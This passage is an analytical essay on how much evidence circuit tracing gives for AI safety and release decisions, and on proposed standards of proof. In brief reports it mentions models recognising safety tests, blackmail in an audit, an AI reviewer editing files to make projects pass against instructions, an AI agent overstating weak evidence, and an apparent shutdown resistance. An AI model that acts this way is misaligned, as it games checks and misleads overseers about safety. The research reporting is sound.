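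Amodei's earlier essay describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and he reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but the exercise was practice on a planted flaw, not part of a decision about whether to release the model.

Neither essay ties a release decision to an attribution graph. These public statements therefore can't support the charge that unconfirmed circuits have decided whether a model was safe to release, or the claim that circuit tracing has already made a release safer. Anthropic may still have used an attribution graph in an audit, because the general phrase "mechanistic interpretability techniques" could easily include circuit tracing.

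Even a circuit-tracing graph in a system card wouldn't show that a safety decision depended on it. A company might include one to explain a strange behaviour that its ordinary tests had already found. The decision depended on the graph only if the company would have decided differently without it. Amodei presents looking inside the model as one of several independent ways to gain confidence, alongside careful training and monitoring of the model in use, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell how much any single piece of evidence affected the decision.

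His argument also shows why companies will feel pressure to rely on evidence from inside the model. Good behaviour in a test means less if the model can detect that it is being tested. The next question is how much reassurance a search with circuit tracing could give.

### What a clean result is worth

Lindsey and colleagues see safety audits as a promising use of their circuit-tracing method. They say they may "get lucky" and catch some problems, but they think the present method would very likely miss the computation that mattered. If a search found no problems and someone included that result in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), they expect it would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

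A clean circuit-tracing result can lower the estimated risk only modestly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that circuit tracing would find the mechanism 25% of the time if it were there and would never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and circuit tracing catches 25 of them. The 75 it misses and the 900 safe models all get a clean result. So 7.7% of the models with a clean result are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models.

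In general, if $p$ is the initial probability of danger and $d$ is the detection rate, then with no false alarms

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

The search lowered the estimate from 10% to 7.7%. Few, if any, release decisions should depend on a difference that small.

The 25% detection rate is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often circuit tracing finds dangerous mechanisms. It is different from the one-quarter rate in the 2025 paper, which is the share of prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight. The true detection rate could be much lower, since a readable graph may still omit the dangerous part, or higher for some kinds of problem.

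Better tools would make a clean result more informative, though perhaps by less than you'd expect. In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If "most" means 60%, a clean result would lower the same 10% chance of a problem to 4.3%. Getting it below 1% would require a detection rate of about 91%.

Auditors can't fully make up for a weak search by repeating it with the same cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because the searches aren't independent. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and each search has a 25% chance of finding it if it exists. If the searches were independent, ten clean results would lower the probability of danger to about 0.6%. But suppose the CLT has no features for half of all dangerous mechanisms, so searches can't find them, and each search finds any other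 dangerous mechanism half the time. The first search still has a 25% chance of success, but ten clean results lower the probability of danger only to 5.3%, and no number of further searches with that CLT would lower it noticeably.

On these assumptions, examining 10,000 graphs and finding nothing provides practically the same evidence as examining ten and finding nothing, which is a reason to be suspicious of large numbers in a safety argument.

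#### When the search finds something

A positive finding can be much more informative. Researchers can easily mislabel a feature, so we should drop the assumption of no false alarms, which would make any positive finding conclusive. Suppose instead that the search wrongly flags 5% of safe models. Of the 1,000 models, it then flags 25 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 36% chance of being dangerous, up from 10%.

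A flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, so the flag isn't enough to conclude that it's dangerous, but it's a very good reason to look further. Suppose the team designs a behavioural test around the suspected mechanism, and it catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first search, a model flagged by both has about a 90% chance of being dangerous.

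The jailbreak case study worked roughly this way. The researchers used the graph to come up with a test, which was to ask the model for no punctuation. The test could still have been valid if the graph was wrong in several respects, because the evidence came from what the model wrote.

The same exploratory graph can be good enough for suggesting what auditors should investigate and nearly useless as evidence that a model is safe. Auditors who follow a false lead lose some time, but being falsely reassured by a graph that shows no problem could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and they couldn't detect that mistake from the graph itself.

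### What EU law asks for

A company might also want to use circuits to satisfy a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, which *Explanation Multiplicity* quotes as amended in 2026, this documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs.

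Neither passage mentions circuits, features or attribution graphs. A provider could offer circuit evidence as part of its account of the system's general logic, but the wording doesn't require it. A description of the system's inputs, purpose and training seems a more natural answer. Ajay Pravin Mahale, who wrote the preprint, calls mechanistic interpretability the "obvious source" of evidence for such documentation, but that is his view of what would be useful, not something the quoted passages say.

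Article 86(1) of the EU AI Act gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan could ask whether the system made the decision or only advised a bank employee, and which facts about them counted. A graph of internal features might help with the second question, but a list of the facts would probably serve most applicants better.

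These provisions therefore allow circuit evidence but don't require it. Amodei argued in 2025 that it should remain optional for the time being, because the practice was too undeveloped to know what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This would also let outsiders see whether attribution graphs had played any part in a decision.

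A provider that chooses to file a circuit takes on an extra burden, because the filing is of little use if a second analyst would file something incompatible. This happened in 73% of pairs in Mahale's study. Mahale also wrote a version for the person affected by a decision, which begins with the part of the input that mattered most. Its simplest form allowed only two statements, yet two analysts would have given that person different ones about 40% of the time. These figures don't apply to attribution graphs, but a provider that filed one would have no comparable figure to offer.

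## Proposed standards of proof and what they would cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to make interpretability findings easier to check, but they disagree about what should count as proof and who should do the checking.

### Two explanations of one network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins its case for audits with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of small network. The network learns to combine permutations. Given two shuffles of five objects, it has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in sequence. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

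Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) recreated the setup and concluded that the network sorts permutations into classes, such as all those that put a particular object in a particular position, and uses the classes to work out the answer. They tested this account with causal experiments, but wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

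Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a set of learned vectors, which accounts for parts of both explanations. Their test of whether you understand a network was unusually strict, because it required guaranteeing the network's accuracy without trying every input. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy. It ran three times faster than checking all the pairs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They couldn't prove anything useful from the earlier explanations alone.

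Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods and want shared guidelines. The example supports guidelines less than they suggest, because resolving the conflict took a stricter test and a new discovery that no guideline would have produced. It does show that reviewers can accept two incompatible accounts of a network vastly simpler than Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also shows how demanding proof can be, since even the best explanation missed the 95% mark for more than half of the networks. A proof of this kind for a production language model seems far out of reach.

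### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after a paper comes out. They propose a public platform for replications, failed attempts and objections too small for a paper of their own. Researchers would turn the practices that proved useful there into guidelines. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if an assumption turned out to be false.

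This could help with circuit tracing. The claim that Haiku has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" depends on the CLT not adding shortcuts that Haiku lacks. If someone showed that large CLTs often add them, people who rely on that claim would get a warning. At present, they would have to come across the new paper themselves.

Most of the suggested guidelines are familiar: testing random samples and reporting the failures, trying the method on a randomised network, and checking whether features recur in a retrained dictionary. Lan and colleagues also want researchers to try a method on models with known mechanisms before trusting it on others. The InterpBench benchmark has 86 such models.

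Their most useful example is an imaginary audit. A hospital wants to use a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors reproduce the main results and find the data sound, but object to measuring success by the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose an intervention raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "not urgent" from 20% each to 40% each, with other words making up the rest. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model is no more likely to choose it over "not urgent". When the auditors measure the gap between the two answers, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite of the expected effect. The auditors bar the study from clinical use until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

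The platform would depend on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues admit that checking other people's work currently earns little prestige. They hope that public portfolios of reviews will change this, but they haven't recruited users yet and don't claim to solve problems such as enforcement. Volunteers couldn't check the Haiku graphs without access to Haiku's weights and CLT, so the platform would mainly improve the record on open models.

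### Grades of evidence

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework for assessing interpretability claims, replaces the choice between "hypothesis" and "fact" with five tiers. Each tier adds to the requirements of the one below.

| Tier | Main addition | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a testable prediction and a measurement | Features with labels but no interventions |
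| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism matters more than disrupting equally many random parts | The circuit for indirect object identification |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is sufficient by itself, and disrupting it mostly spares other behaviour | The greater-than circuit |
| Triangulated | Methods with different weaknesses agree | Induction heads |
| Validated within scope | Every part has an explanation, and a numerical prediction came true after the researchers stated it | A toy transformer that does modular addition |

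There are two further verdicts, "disconfirmed" and "underdetermined". The second would suit the dispute over whether models add numbers with a bag of heuristics or a single algorithm.

A claim must meet every requirement of a tier, so its weakest kind of evidence determines where it ranks. Under this rule, the Dallas finding in Haiku stays at "proposed" because Lindsey and colleagues reported no comparison with random features. That seems harsh, since the experiment made the model answer "Constantinople" and the finding is still placed in the same tier as an untested label.

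Running the comparison wouldn't necessarily help. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps, random features often suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but the labelled features were much better at producing the intended new answer. On a literal reading of the second tier, those findings would still fail. The framework could avoid this by accepting successful swaps as evidence.

It's too lenient in another respect, because only the top tier explicitly requires researchers to state a prediction before confirming it. A team could choose its prompts, layers and thresholds after seeing the results and still reach the third tier. The tiers therefore describe the kinds of evidence well, but they don't replace a confirmatory test.

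### Letting software rerun the experiments

Reviewers rarely have time to run the code behind a paper. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system built to do this for them. The system compares a study's claims with its code, reruns the experiments, and checks whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

They tested the software on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Human reviewers using the same checklists found 87 failures. The software caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. In one project, an AI agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, switching off a supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components. One of the human-written projects lacked the code for two experiments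 in its paper.

Some of the 51 extra failures could be false alarms, because the team counted a failure if any of three runs reported it. The reviewers rated the software's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three had co-written the paper, and only one of them looked at each project. Over 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this is less serious than it sounds, because the failures included missing packages and errors that an AI agent fixed a few steps later.

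Rerunning the code was still worthwhile. When the software could only read the report, or could see the code but not run it, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. The software takes half an hour to an hour per project, compared with an average of 2.2 hours for a person. However, in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, despite instructions not to, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

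This kind of check mostly burdens authors, who have to supply working code and data. Only Anthropic could run it for the Haiku studies. It would also miss some of the problems that matter most in circuit tracing. If researchers tried 20 layers and wrote code only for the best one, the software could still reproduce their result. Bai and colleagues accept that passing the check doesn't guarantee quality.

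### Stricter measures or useful results?

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks fully and should reward rigour much more than they do now. He wants better ways to measure explanations of features and circuits. To test a feature's label, you could replace the feature's real activations with those expected from the label and see whether the model still works. To test a circuit, you could scramble everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and check whether the behaviour persists.

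Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. This creates an incentive problem, because a team that adopts a stricter measure may do much more work for a result that looks no more impressive. Gao thinks the field should solve this by giving such work more credit. He describes circuit tracing as giving up some rigour so that it can work on frontier models.

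Gao's standard would improve the science, but a company can't use it to choose between methods that all score zero. His favoured approach involves training new, sparser models whose circuits are easier to read, but this doesn't directly explain a model that a company already wants to release. One reader replied that perfectly answering even one question about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it.

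In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his team instead propose judging interpretability by its results on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal such as detecting deception in future ones. One example is finding a goal that another team has secretly trained into a model. Another is correctly predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

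They reached this view partly through their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately these reconstructed a model's activations, and later felt they had learned little from this about whether the method was useful. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't.

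They also insist on trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down, they read its written reasoning and found it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once they clarified that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Tracing a circuit would have been a slow way to find that out. But they also credit interpretability with unexpected discoveries inside models, including implicit planning, and say attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who can easily make them.

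Proxy tasks have weaknesses too. The Google DeepMind team warns that researchers can get better at a proxy without getting closer to the goal. For example, they might build a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". For exploratory projects, the team recommends about two weeks of free investigation, then a search for a task that validates the findings. This is a sensible way to decide whether to continue a project, but a task chosen to suit a finding is a weak confirmatory test of it.

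| Proposal | What it requires | Who does most of the work | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous review | A shared record of objections, failures and assumptions | Volunteers | Claims about closed models |
| Tiers | Several kinds of evidence for each claim | Authors, then graders | Choices made after seeing the results |
| Automated checks | Working code and data | Authors, then software | Bad choices built into the code |
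| Stricter measures | Explanations that survive harsher tests | Researchers, mostly on small models | Methods that are useful but incomplete |
| Proxy tasks | Better results than simple methods achieve | Researchers and people who build the tasks | Failures that the task doesn't resemble |

### Would such standards stifle discovery?

Jack Lindsey, first author of the Haiku case studies, likes objective tasks as a final check but doesn't find them particularly helpful during research, according to Nanda's team. One of his projects, they write, began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant persona. Only then could they ask something testable, such as whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to jailbreak.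 If they had started by looking for a proxy task, the project might have failed.

A standard applied only at publication could still do harm. If a conference had refused to publish the rabbit poem study until it included tests on 100 new poems, other teams would have had to wait to study rhyme planning in dozens of open models. Their work revealed differences between models that testing another hundred poems in Haiku couldn't have. Such a rule would also favour the findings that are easiest to confirm.

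Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. That helps, but people can still agree on the wrong guideline. In 2024, a committee of experts might well have required every paper on sparse autoencoders to report reconstruction error, a measure that Nanda's team later regretted relying on.

A better reply is to attach the standard to the use of a claim and leave publication alone, as the auditors in the hospital example do. A rule of this kind might have three levels:

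- **Suggesting what to investigate.** Anyone can use an attribution graph for this, with no further test.
- **Describing how a model generally behaves.** The person making the claim has to say how many cases the researchers tried and how many failed.
- **Justifying a release or a weaker safeguard.** Someone has to test the claim on new cases, with the analysis fixed beforehand.

Under this rule, Lindsey and colleagues could have published their analysis of the rabbit poem as they did, but Anthropic would have needed to add a clause to its public summary. A company that wanted to argue that a model has no hidden plans because nobody found any in its graphs would need a confirmatory study, including evidence that the method finds such plans when they exist.

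This rule would be hard to enforce. A hospital can refuse to use a model because it is separate from the researchers and has different interests. Conference reviewers can't enforce the rule because they control publication, which it deliberately leaves unrestricted. Regulators could attach conditions to use, but Lan and colleagues describe current regulations as requiring transparency without specifying how to achieve it. That leaves AI companies to apply the standard to themselves.

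The people who explore a model may also help to assess it, which is awkward. Lindsey's team worked on the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could recognise some of its safety tests. When the team subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%. This exploratory work was valuable, and because it warned of a possible safety problem, there was little reason to withhold it until a confirmatory study had been done.

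But the team could choose which directions to subtract. Subtracting any of several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours under study, and the researchers kept experimenting. A team hoping for good news could have stopped at one of those and reported that the model behaved well even when it didn't suspect a test. Requiring confirmation of important claims wouldn't prevent this unless someone had decided in advance which directions to try and what result would count as reassuring.

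When the same team explores a model, publishes the findings and advises on its release, there may also be no clear point at which a hypothesis starts being treated as evidence. Researchers who have spent months looking at graphs will bring their impressions to the release meeting even if nobody cites a graph. A company could reduce the problem by having a second team choose the test cases and keep them secret, and by listing in its release decision each finding it relied on and who tested it. This would take staff and time, and the company would still be judging itself. Outside evaluators would be more independent, but they would need access to the model and its CLT, which companies have commercial and security reasons to restrict.

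### A confirmatory test of rhyme planning

For some findings, the test itself wouldn't be very expensive. Suppose Anthropic wanted to support the claim that Haiku often prepares a rhyme before starting a line. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Explore.** The researchers take one set of poems and do whatever they like with it. They draw graphs, relabel features, and try different layers and strengths.
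2. **Lock the analysis.** They record one range of layers, one multiplier and a rule for choosing features. The planned word differs between poems, so they can't list every feature beforehand. The rule might select the five features on the newline token that most strongly promote the word Haiku will use to end the next line.
3. **Lock the criterion.** Suppressing those features at the newline must make the line end in a different word that still rhymes with the first line. A pronouncing dictionary decides what rhymes, so nobody has to judge whether "hare" counts as "rabbit".
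4. **Draw new poems.** A colleague who took no part in the exploration picks 100 first lines at random from a collection the researchers haven't used. Poems that Haiku doesn't rhyme in the first place drop out, and the colleague replaces them. Poems where the rule finds no suitable features stay in and count as failures.
5. **Run the comparison.** For each poem, Haiku writes the line once without interference, once with the selected features suppressed, and once with equally many random features suppressed. The random features come from the same layers and token and are about equally active. Haiku always takes its most likely next token, so that chance differences between runs don't look like effects.

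The number of poems determines how precise the answer is. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate in $n$ poems, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval runs from about 30% to 70% with 10 successes in 20 poems, and from about 40% to 60% with 50 in 100. If the team had defined "often" beforehand as more than a third of poems, the claim would pass with 100 poems but not with 20, although half of the interventions worked in both cases. The team would need about 380 poems to narrow the interval to 45% to 55%.

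A much smaller sample can show that the selected features matter at all. If random features succeeded in 2 of 20 poems, their interval would be about 3% to 30%, which barely touches the selected features' interval of 30% to 70%. So 20 poems might be enough to establish that the mechanism exists, but a useful estimate of how often Haiku uses it takes a hundred or more.

With 100 poems, Haiku has to write only 300 short lines, and the original study had already injected words into 25 poems. The greater drawback is that a real mechanism may fail the test if the locked layer range is poorly chosen, and the researchers will then need another 100 unseen poems to try again.

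Because the criterion concerns only the last word, Haiku could pass by settling on a rhyme early, even if it didn't write the rest of the line to suit it. Testing whether it did would need another criterion, such as whether the words before the ending favour the new rhyme once the intervention stops. A failure wouldn't show that Haiku improvises, because the CLT may lack the right features. Testing with one CLT also couldn't show whether another would lead to the same conclusion.

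The result would also apply only to Haiku and to the kind of poem in the collection. Researchers can sample thousands of poems and score them with a dictionary, but they have no comparable collection of hidden goals. They could plant goals in models and count how often circuit tracing finds them, though a method that finds planted goals might still miss one that arose in ordinary training.
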